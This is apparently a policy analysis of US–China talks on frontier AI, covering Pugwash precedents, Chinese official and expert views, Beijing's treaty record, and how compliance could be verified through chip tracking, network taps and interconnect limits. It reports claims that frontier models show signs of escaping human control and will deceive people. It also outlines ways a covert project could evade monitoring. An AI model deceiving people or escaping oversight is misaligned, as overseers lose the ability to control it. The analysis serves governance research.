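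These policies also did not stop Anthropic from building Mythos, whose hacking abilities come close to what the Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids.

### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Supporters of unofficial AI talks often point to the Cold War. From 1957, Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences. Gardels presents IDAIS as a similar exchange and says Pugwash influenced several treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

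The test ban case has a kind of document that the AI cases lack. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent in the autumn of 1962, Kennedy agreed with Khrushchev that a recent Pugwash conference had produced "interesting suggestions". The scientists had proposed unmanned seismic stations to detect underground explosions. Kennedy thought the two or three stations Khrushchev wanted in earthquake zones were far too few, and he insisted on some inspections as well, because an instrument might not tell a bomb from an earthquake. The two leaders were still bargaining over the stations in January 1963, when Khrushchev told Kennedy he would move two of them, but they couldn't agree on inspections.

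This proves that an idea from an unofficial meeting reached both leaders, but the idea didn't become part of the treaty. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and Kennedy wrote in his letter that the two sides already seemed to agree on those. It left out underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect. The governments also had their own scientific advice. In 1958 they had sponsored an official Conference of Experts in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive.

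Pugwash may have helped in less visible ways. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises a review of the historical literature. That review cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences for both treaties. Karnofsky found the case fairly strong but had not examined a detailed study of it.

Historians have studied the ABM Treaty more closely than any other case. American scientists feared that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make war more likely. A country facing such defences would build more warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the enemy's surviving missiles.

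The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues of this, and that those colleagues persuaded the Soviet leadership. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checks each step of the argument. The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. The head of their delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, which two Americans who knew him credited for the change.

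It is less clear whether the scientists then changed their leaders' minds. They could reach Brezhnev and other senior figures, but there is little direct evidence of what they said. Soviet leaders began to use the American argument in negotiations, though perhaps only because it made a deal easier. The leaders may also have decided that missile defences wouldn't work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks this explanation is about as likely as the one in which the scientists' argument was crucial.

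Events in the United States also mattered. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress began to listen to the scientists who said the system was easy to defeat. Von Hippel says President Nixon was then forced to trade the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

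Participants' claims about their influence need care. In 1972 the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, credited its proposals with six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty, according to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he was writing to justify continued government support. People who organise or pay for AI dialogues have a similar reason to emphasise their successes.

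Pugwash is also famous partly because it seems to have worked. A commenter researching arms control for a doctorate warned Rani about choosing a case because of its outcome. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a fair answer, but we can't use Pugwash to estimate how often an ordinary dialogue succeeds.

### When companies own the technology

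The Soviet state owned its missiles, so a leader persuaded to limit them could give the order. Edelman points out that AI is largely "a private sector invention" and that no state has a monopoly on it. An American president who accepted the scientists' argument would still need legal authority over several rich companies. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but they also train models for profit, and anyone can copy the weights they publish.

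Private ownership gives scientists a second way to have influence. Company researchers attend some of the dialogues and could change how their employers test models without waiting for governments. They would find it much harder to arrange a pause in profitable development. Revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), and employees can't easily ask investors to give that up.

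Unofficial contact may also matter less now than it did during the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Chinese and American AI researchers read one another's papers and meet at ordinary conferences, so they could hear most of the arguments without an unofficial dialogue. The dialogues can still offer privacy and long conversations with former officials.

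But the biggest difference is probably what leaders would have to give up. Soviet leaders may have had doubts about missile defence, whereas Trump and Xi both expect AI to make their countries richer and stronger. Pugwash is therefore a better precedent for an agreement on terrorists or nuclear launch, under which each side would give up little, than for a halt to frontier AI.

### Are the Chinese participants independent?

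Critics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. Most work for state universities or institutes, and some are former officials. The worry has a precedent in Pugwash, where China's government controlled its delegation and used it to pursue state interests, according to one reviewer in Evangelista and colleagues' forum. A Chinese expert who accepts a red line today might have changed their mind, or might be repeating a position Beijing has already approved.

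The Soviet case suggests that state control can also help these dialogues influence policy. Rani describes how Soviet leaders took notice in 1967 when a scientist and a military official in their own delegation disagreed about missile defence. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported to the top leadership. Soviet leaders heard the American argument because they were watching their scientists. Some American delegates also kept in close touch with the White House. An expert with no connection to the state could speak more freely but would have less chance of changing government policy.

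Another complaint is that the same people keep meeting. Andrew Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, along with Yi Zeng and Concordia's Brian Tse. Several statements signed by many of the same people are weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than the same number signed by separate groups. The participants may also become too hopeful, which would help explain the optimism of the Track II group in Kimmel's poll.

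Participants reply that repeated meetings build trust. The Pugwash evidence supports this, since the head of the Soviet delegation was persuaded only after several conversations. A new group of experts each year would represent more opinions but might never get beyond opening positions.

Critics also fear that Beijing uses the meetings to lobby against export controls or collect information. The controls did come up in Geneva and in the digital economy dialogue. Some Chinese commentators are suspicious of the talks too. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. American critics similarly called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

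Edelman replies that unofficial experts only offer ideas, which governments are free to reject. This answers the worry about lobbying well, because an American professor who hears a complaint about chips can't change the rules. It doesn't address spying, because rejecting a proposal doesn't recover a secret. Singer's advice for official talks would help here. The two sides could discuss how to organise tests for dangerous behaviour without sharing specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data.

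Supporters can also argue that the talks cost so little that even a small chance of helping to prevent a nuclear war would justify the expense. The leaders of the American Pugwash group estimated in 1963 that they needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 money by Karnofsky's calculation.

### What records would settle the question

Evangelista could test the claims about Pugwash because he had access to archives in Moscow, including those of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Even with those files, much remains unknown about the advice Soviet leaders received. China is unlikely to open comparable files soon.

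The American side of the nuclear case should be easier to check. Briefing papers for Geneva and drafts of the Lima statement would show who first proposed the sentence on human control and whether anyone cited the Brookings group. The public can request records from Biden's White House from January 2030, though classified papers may take much longer. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, could say now what they took from the unofficial talks. The most useful source would be a Chinese official who could explain why Beijing accepted the sentence in November 2024.

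A draft agenda for the May 2026 summit would almost settle whether the IDAIS meeting in London put non-state actors on the agenda. If a draft from before 17 April already listed them, the meeting didn't put them there. To find out whether the red lines influenced the Shanghai framework, researchers could ask the people who wrote it where they got its thresholds.

Organisers could make future claims of influence much easier to test by depositing a dated copy of every proposal in an archive. Researchers could then compare the proposals with later policy and count the failures as well as the successes.

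## Does Beijing fear the same dangers, and would it keep a bargain?

People in the American AI industry often argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them add that they aren't China experts, according to Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). The argument doesn't separate what Chinese leaders believe about AI, what they want from an agreement, and whether they would keep one. A government might fear runaway AI and still cheat because it suspects its rival of cheating. It might also keep a treaty about a danger it hardly fears, if the terms are good enough.

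### A warning in the Party's journal

The strongest official Chinese statement on loss of control appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In an essay on governing AI globally, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

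Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that collects Chinese reactions. The post also cautions that some Chinese readers take the key term in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", that the essay may express only the journal's view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

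The warning also takes up only one sentence, after others on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That is an odd place to start if human survival is at stake, but Qing thinks broad agreement is out of reach for now, and blames export controls and rivalry for stalling work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

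On 27 November the journal's website reran the passage on dangers with the warning intact, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it. An official who wants to raise loss of control in Beijing can now cite a Party journal, which is probably safer than citing a Western scientist. But this is far from enough to show that Xi shares the fear.

### Leaders, diplomats and the security minister

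Xi's words carry more weight but are milder. In July he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", but he did not say how likely he thinks it is. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty, quotes this call first in its list of statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

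MIRI wants a treaty and looked for encouraging statements, so its memo can't show how typical they are. Seven of the 12 entries cover what the Chinese government has said or signed, and only two of those quote a warning about AI escaping human control. Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework, for example, could also come from a government that mainly wanted access to technology. Zeng Yi, a scientist who has spoken about superintelligence since at least 2023, appears in four entries. None of the 12 entries quotes an official offering to limit what Chinese companies may train.

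China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described different worries in an essay on 13 September 2026. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), he put threats to social stability first, citing deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", and put cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction. He reportedly saw an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026).

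Puel (2026) likewise argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from preserving Party control. Unemployment is a related fear. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that concern about AI displacing workers has risen sharply in two years and, as far as outsiders can tell, has reached senior officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety.

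The Party can deal with most of these dangers by itself, through censorship, policing and labour policy. It needs Washington's help mainly with the danger that an AI system built in California gets out of control, a danger its security minister left out.

### Standards, laws and scientists

Chinese technical guidance does cover loss of control. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and also covers cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

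The framework is only guidance. The binding rules come largely from the Cyberspace Administration, whose head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. A developer must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public, and much of that assessment concerns political content. China could adapt this system to check for dangerous capabilities, since the state can already hold back a product.

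China has been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. In his July speech, Xi said China was "continuously improving" its laws and regulations on AI. He did not say whether new laws would restrict how companies train models or only how they sell them.

Asia Society describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a network of existing institutions, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The network does no testing itself, though several of its members do. MIRI calls it "China's own AI safety institute", which makes it sound like the American and British government bodies that test models.

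Some of the scientists behind it are openly alarmed. Andrew Yao said in June 2025 that large models, once intelligent enough, will deceive people. Zeng thinks a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. In April 2026 he joined a panel with Senator Sanders and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. According to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng said that he and Xue had backed a call to stop superintelligence because nobody has a practical way to keep it safe.

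Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so these are insiders' opinions. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectual leaders help shape Chinese policy, and that not all of it comes from Xi. They may already be influencing policy on AI safety. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still tied to geopolitical competition. But Chinese leaders also hear from advisers who want faster growth, and we can't tell from the scientists' warnings whose advice the leaders take.

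### Would a frightened government publish the weights?

China's open-weight models are the best evidence that Beijing does not deeply fear AI. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and an independent ranking placed it fourth among 189 models, according to Zhou Li's September 2026 essay on AI and global governance. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also published the weights of powerful models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

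One test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Mythos 5 overall. Still, Anthropic restricted the first Mythos because of its hacking abilities, while anyone can download GLM-5.3, including the criminals and terrorists both governments say they want to stop. Zhipu promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risks. Zhou treats the score as a success for Chinese industry, not as a warning.

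Beijing could fear future systems and still think the models Chinese companies now release openly are too weak to escape control. Open release also helps a country that is short of chips win users abroad. Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*. If Beijing ordered this for safety reasons, the order would be better evidence of fear than any speech, but Beijing could also give the same order to protect a commercial or military advantage.

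Company practice is also discouraging. Half of the leading developers in Concordia's count had reported no safety test results in the past year. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AI to match humans but don't really expect superintelligence, which would give them little reason to fear losing control of one.

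But American companies also race while their chief executives warn of catastrophe, so racing is weak evidence of what anyone believes. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects that within a year AI will write certain specialised code as well as Liu does. Liu keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway, and particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Many American researchers would recognise this reasoning, though Liu is worried about jobs and concentrated power rather than extinction.

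The official phrase "secure and controllable" is also inconclusive because, as Kimmel points out, it can mean safe from foreign threats. When Chinese regulators told banks in 2014 to move to "secure and controllable" computer equipment, foreign suppliers understood this as pressure to buy Chinese. In July 2026 Xi used the phrase to introduce his remarks on both human control and overstretched national security, so he probably had both meanings in mind.

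### What Beijing wants from an agreement

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that these attacks were mostly about how Amodei described China and his wish to tighten export controls so that American companies could keep their lead, and had little to do with slowing down.

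Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the Chinese technology and policy community outside the government was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown would work. In conversations, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing down as one response. People who talk to an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, so these conversations show only that a slowdown has some support.

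A Chinese negotiator would presumably ask for looser chip controls, equal status with Washington in writing the rules, and room for Chinese industry to grow. Even a government that feared losing control of AI could reasonably make these demands, since it would still have to coexist with the United States afterwards. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Beijing would therefore need to gain from the terms, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

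The terms Beijing would accept may depend on how far ahead it thinks the United States is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese policy has swung between growth and control since 2017. Leaders have tended to regulate more when they thought China's technology and economy were strong, and less when they thought the country was falling behind. If that pattern holds, Anthropic's plan to negotiate from a wide lead could make Beijing less willing to accept limits.

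### Promises China has kept and broken

Sceptics usually start with the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun in 2014, the year the United States charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two more men, who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security.

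*Anarchy in the AI Arms Race* (Sarin, 2026) cites the FBI's claim that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of every other major nation combined. The programme's size alone doesn't prove that China broke the 2015 agreement, which did not cover ordinary spying. The criminal charges are more relevant, and they also bear on AI because the agreement was a political commitment without inspections, like everything the two governments have signed on AI so far.

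When China's military refused a call from the United States in 2023, China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking because it had shot down the balloon. The refusal broke no treaty, but it suggests that Beijing sees a crisis line partly as a favour it can withdraw when it is angry. The new incident channel would be most useful at such moments.

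China has also refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, and says the bigger powers should cut theirs first. It held one round of arms control talks with Washington in November 2023, then suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. This refusal doesn't show that China would break an agreement, and it may even mean that Beijing avoids promises it doesn't intend to keep. But it makes a freeze on AI hard to imagine while the United States has most of the world's computing power.

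Treaty supporters prefer the examples of chemical weapons and the ozone layer. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production sites, and has let inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times. The US State Department has said it can't certify that China complies fully, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs with possible military uses. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking compliance. China also gains from the convention, which requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

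The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to a fund that would help poorer ones pay for substitutes. China stopped nearly all production of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, in 2007, more than two years before its deadline. In 2018 scientists announced that global emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had been using it illegally. Beijing tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back.

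As far as anyone knows, only private companies cheated on the CFC-11 ban, not the Chinese government. Under an AI treaty, Beijing would likewise have to control companies with a strong reason to break the rules. Outsiders caught the CFC-11 cheating without entering China, but a secret training run would be harder to detect from abroad because it releases no such gas.

China has a better record of keeping agreements when outsiders could check its compliance and complying required little sacrifice. Its record under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties doesn't show what its leaders would do under a halt to frontier AI, which they would find a much greater sacrifice.

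### Why Beijing doubts Washington

Chinese negotiators can respond with examples of the United States leaving agreements. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019. Trump also abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China helped negotiate, and has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. The United States did finish destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after an extended deadline.

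The withdrawals from the ABM and missile treaties were lawful, because both treaties let a party leave after giving notice. A lawful withdrawal from an AI treaty could still harm a country that had already dismantled data centres or revealed where they were. Senate approval wouldn't prevent this, since both presidents withdrew without asking the Senate again.

Asia Society says the Geneva channel for official AI talks ended in the transition from Biden to Trump, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side. American policy can also seem to change from one day to the next. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC meeting, then said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. China's record of their meeting gives few details, so Beijing may not have known what it was supposed to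 have agreed to.

### Who would carry out a deal

Asia Society argues that the two governments would struggle to carry out an agreement even if both presidents wanted one and meant to keep it, because of an "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test a frontier model can't tell companies what to do. That authority mostly belongs to officials who can't test the models.

| Task | United States | China |
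|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by voluntary agreement with developers | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other research institutes |
| Set danger thresholds | Security agencies, in a classified scheme mainly about hacking | Standards committee, through guidance; no agency is responsible for frontier risk |
| Lead the talks | Treasury | Economic vice-premier, with the commerce and foreign ministries |
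| Restrict a model | Commerce Department, by export controls | Cyberspace Administration, by registration |

The American testing centre has the most expertise in the US government but little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now. An executive order that month encouraged but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so Washington has some expertise it could use in talks.

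China's foreign ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank to direct the planning agency, the internet regulator or the armed forces. The research institutes that test models can't impose rules on companies. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

If the two governments agreed that no company should release a model above a certain level of hacking ability, they would need a shared test, someone on each side able to run it, and someone able to stop a release. Asia Society therefore expects the talks to take at least one or two years and to produce several limited arrangements, beginning with hacking and biological weapons. It thinks the talks might cover the risk of losing control of AI only in the most optimistic case.

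This explains why summit promises produce so little, but weak institutions may also result from weak political will. The United States created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, two years before the first nuclear test ban, because President Kennedy wanted negotiations. Xi could presumably put one agency in charge of frontier AI if he thought it urgent. Asia Society accepts that distrust is the more fundamental problem, and hopes the talks will push both sides to build the institutions they lack.

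The regulator proposed in Congress would fill much of the American gap, and a new president could not abolish it by decree because a statute would create it. On the Chinese side, Asia Society is watching whether Beijing includes Zeng Yi in its delegation.

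## Could each side check that the other complies?

A secret training run, unlike illegal CFC-11 production, releases no gas that foreign monitoring stations could detect. It produces a file that can fit on a hard drive, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's science advisers, computing power is suitable for monitoring because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough to build frontier models.

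Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that nobody is hiding others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a review from Oxford University, concluded that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which makes the conclusion more persuasive. But the effort would be large, since one of its schemes requires designing, manufacturing and installing special hardware in both countries.

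### Counting chips as they leave the factory

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and testing to a registered data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

This is easier because so few factories can make AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. *Introducing Plan A* is an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of the new scenario. It calls this step easy because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries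 closely tied to them. It adds that something similar is already in place, so a deal would mainly tighten the restrictions and let both countries take part in the audits. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so its owner would have good reason to let them in.

Chips made in China are harder to count. Investigators could trace much of the existing stock through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records, but those records would not cover chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. American inspectors would need to enter SMIC's plants and compare its accounts with the materials and machines going in. The MIRI draft counts Chinese chips by the same measure as American ones and lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among the clusters that owners would have to register.

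A forecast cited by Anthropic suggests that Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. If so, hiding part of it would not yet give China a large secret stock of chips. Hidden production will become a bigger problem as Chinese output grows. Export controls make it worse in one respect, because they encourage China to build a supply chain that American officials can't see.

### Registering and locating data centres

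Each country would then register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. It is already possible to find large unregistered sites. The judgements in the table are from Scher and colleagues. The power figures are based on each H100 drawing about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| H100s in one place | Approximate power | How hard to find |
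|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easy for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 140 kilowatts | May be quite difficult |

A site drawing 14 megawatts could pass for a factory, since it uses about as much electricity as 11,000 American homes, but the largest sites could not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site that should have a capacity of a gigawatt and cover almost as much land as Manhattan. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months from August 2024.

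Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the big sites within days or weeks. Moving smaller clusters into monitored buildings would take longer because it might require new construction. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips in a registered data centre can run an existing model for customers, which both treaty designs allow, or train a forbidden one. Inspectors need to tell which is happening without seeing customers' messages or the operator's trade secrets.

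One way to check compliance is to limit how much data passes between racks of chips. In ordinary training, the racks must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a rack that is answering questions sends out little more than text. If each rack were limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and training normally needs a new update every few seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits of this kind distinguished training from running a model. Inspectors would see only how much data moved, so they would learn few secrets.

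A determined cheat could train using a method that needs less communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, a fairly small model, compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them once every 30 steps. If that method worked for a model with a trillion weights, the 10-megabyte limit might slow training by only a factor of ten. Nobody has published a test with the thousands of racks that a frontier run would need. A limit tight enough to stop such methods could also interfere with legitimate services that send out a lot of data, such as video generators.

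Network taps give inspectors more detail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works roughly as follows:

1. A tap on each cable copies everything that enters or leaves the cluster.
2. A device computes a "hash" of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector gets the hash, and the operator keeps the data.
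3. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the operator must produce data that matches their hashes.
4. Computers with no outside connection run those jobs again and check that the results agree.

Random checks can catch large-scale cheating with little computing power. If the checking computers have 1% of the cluster's power and need ten times as much work to repeat a job, they can check one record in a thousand. An operator who slipped in 1,000 false records would escape detection with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 5,000 false records, the chance falls below 1%. Hiding a large training run would take far more false records than that, if each record covers only a small amount of computing.

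The two countries would also have to decide who builds the checking computers. China would worry that an American-built machine could leak its secrets, while American inspectors could not rule out that a Chinese-built one would report false results. Physical isolation might cut leaks to about 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-weight model would take around 250 years, but stealing a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a minute.

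A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this problem by letting an operator prove that it ran an approved model without revealing anything else. But in small experiments, producing such a proof took more than a million times as much computing as the original job. Periodically wiping a rack's memory would stop an operator from building up a forbidden model there, but an early test took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

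Processors and network chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. China would still have to trust that an American manufacturer had not given someone the keys to forge the proof. Scher and colleagues think current chips have too many security flaws for remote monitoring. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat, and they think owners could retrofit existing chips in another year or two.

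The taps might be ready sooner. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one or two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations developing it and may be optimistic. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines taps with repeated computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, such as whether an optical signal is still strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps. A working system therefore seems possible in one or two years, but that seems fast for equipping every large data centre in both countries.

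Money is less of an obstacle. Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Until the equipment works, the MIRI draft would rely on inspectors who stay on site. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

All these methods depend on a clear difference between training a model and running it, and that difference is shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from its attempts. A cheat could run the attempts in a monitored data centre, where they would look like ordinary use, and do the learning on a small hidden cluster. Monitoring becomes harder still once models can do AI research, because inspectors have to know what a permitted model is working on. Scher and colleagues warn that this might eventually become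 impossible.

### Looking for hidden sites

A government that suspected a secret data centre would start with the tools it already has: satellites, electricity records, intercepted messages and spies. The MIRI draft would forbid countries from hiding their sites from each other's satellites, as American and Soviet arms treaties did. It would also let people who reported a hidden site get asylum for themselves and their families, and prevent companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against them.

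If the Executive Council approved a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, so nobody could easily remove thousands of chips. But an operator could delete a model in much less time, and inspectors might find undeclared chips with no record of what they had computed. The draft deals with this by making the undeclared cluster itself a violation.

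Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and the inspectors would need its approval. Twenty would be enough to follow up a few good leads, but far too few to search every warehouse that uses a lot of electricity.

### What the missing chips could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties to Plan A could account for 98.5% of existing chips. To see what the rest might do, suppose that a country had 10 million H100-equivalents. This is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, not an estimate of any country's stock. The missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. If they ran for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform

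150,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other cases. In the most favourable case, only 0.1% of the chips escape, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range. The largest number comes from that group's own story of a covert Chinese project.

| Assumption | Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
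| 0.1% of 10 million | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.5% of 10 million | 150,000 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Plan A's covert project | 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

These are large amounts. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. The 150,000 missing chips could therefore match the training computation of a typical 2026 Claude model in about three weeks, if their owners could gather them in one place and had engineers as good as Anthropic's.

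Plan A's supporters still think a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, mainly because AI research takes many experiments as well as one big training run. In their scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, about 200 times as many as the covert project has. The hidden chips would also wear out or become outdated within several years, and inspectors at the factories would make them hard to replace. The project could overcome this disadvantage by finding a radically better design, but according to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such leaps have rarely come from research with little computing power.

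The size of the gap makes this plausible, but a decade is a very uncertain estimate. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the argument. But he says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and under Plan A a hidden project could learn about those from published papers. The plan is meant to limit this advantage by letting AI improve mainly through more computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

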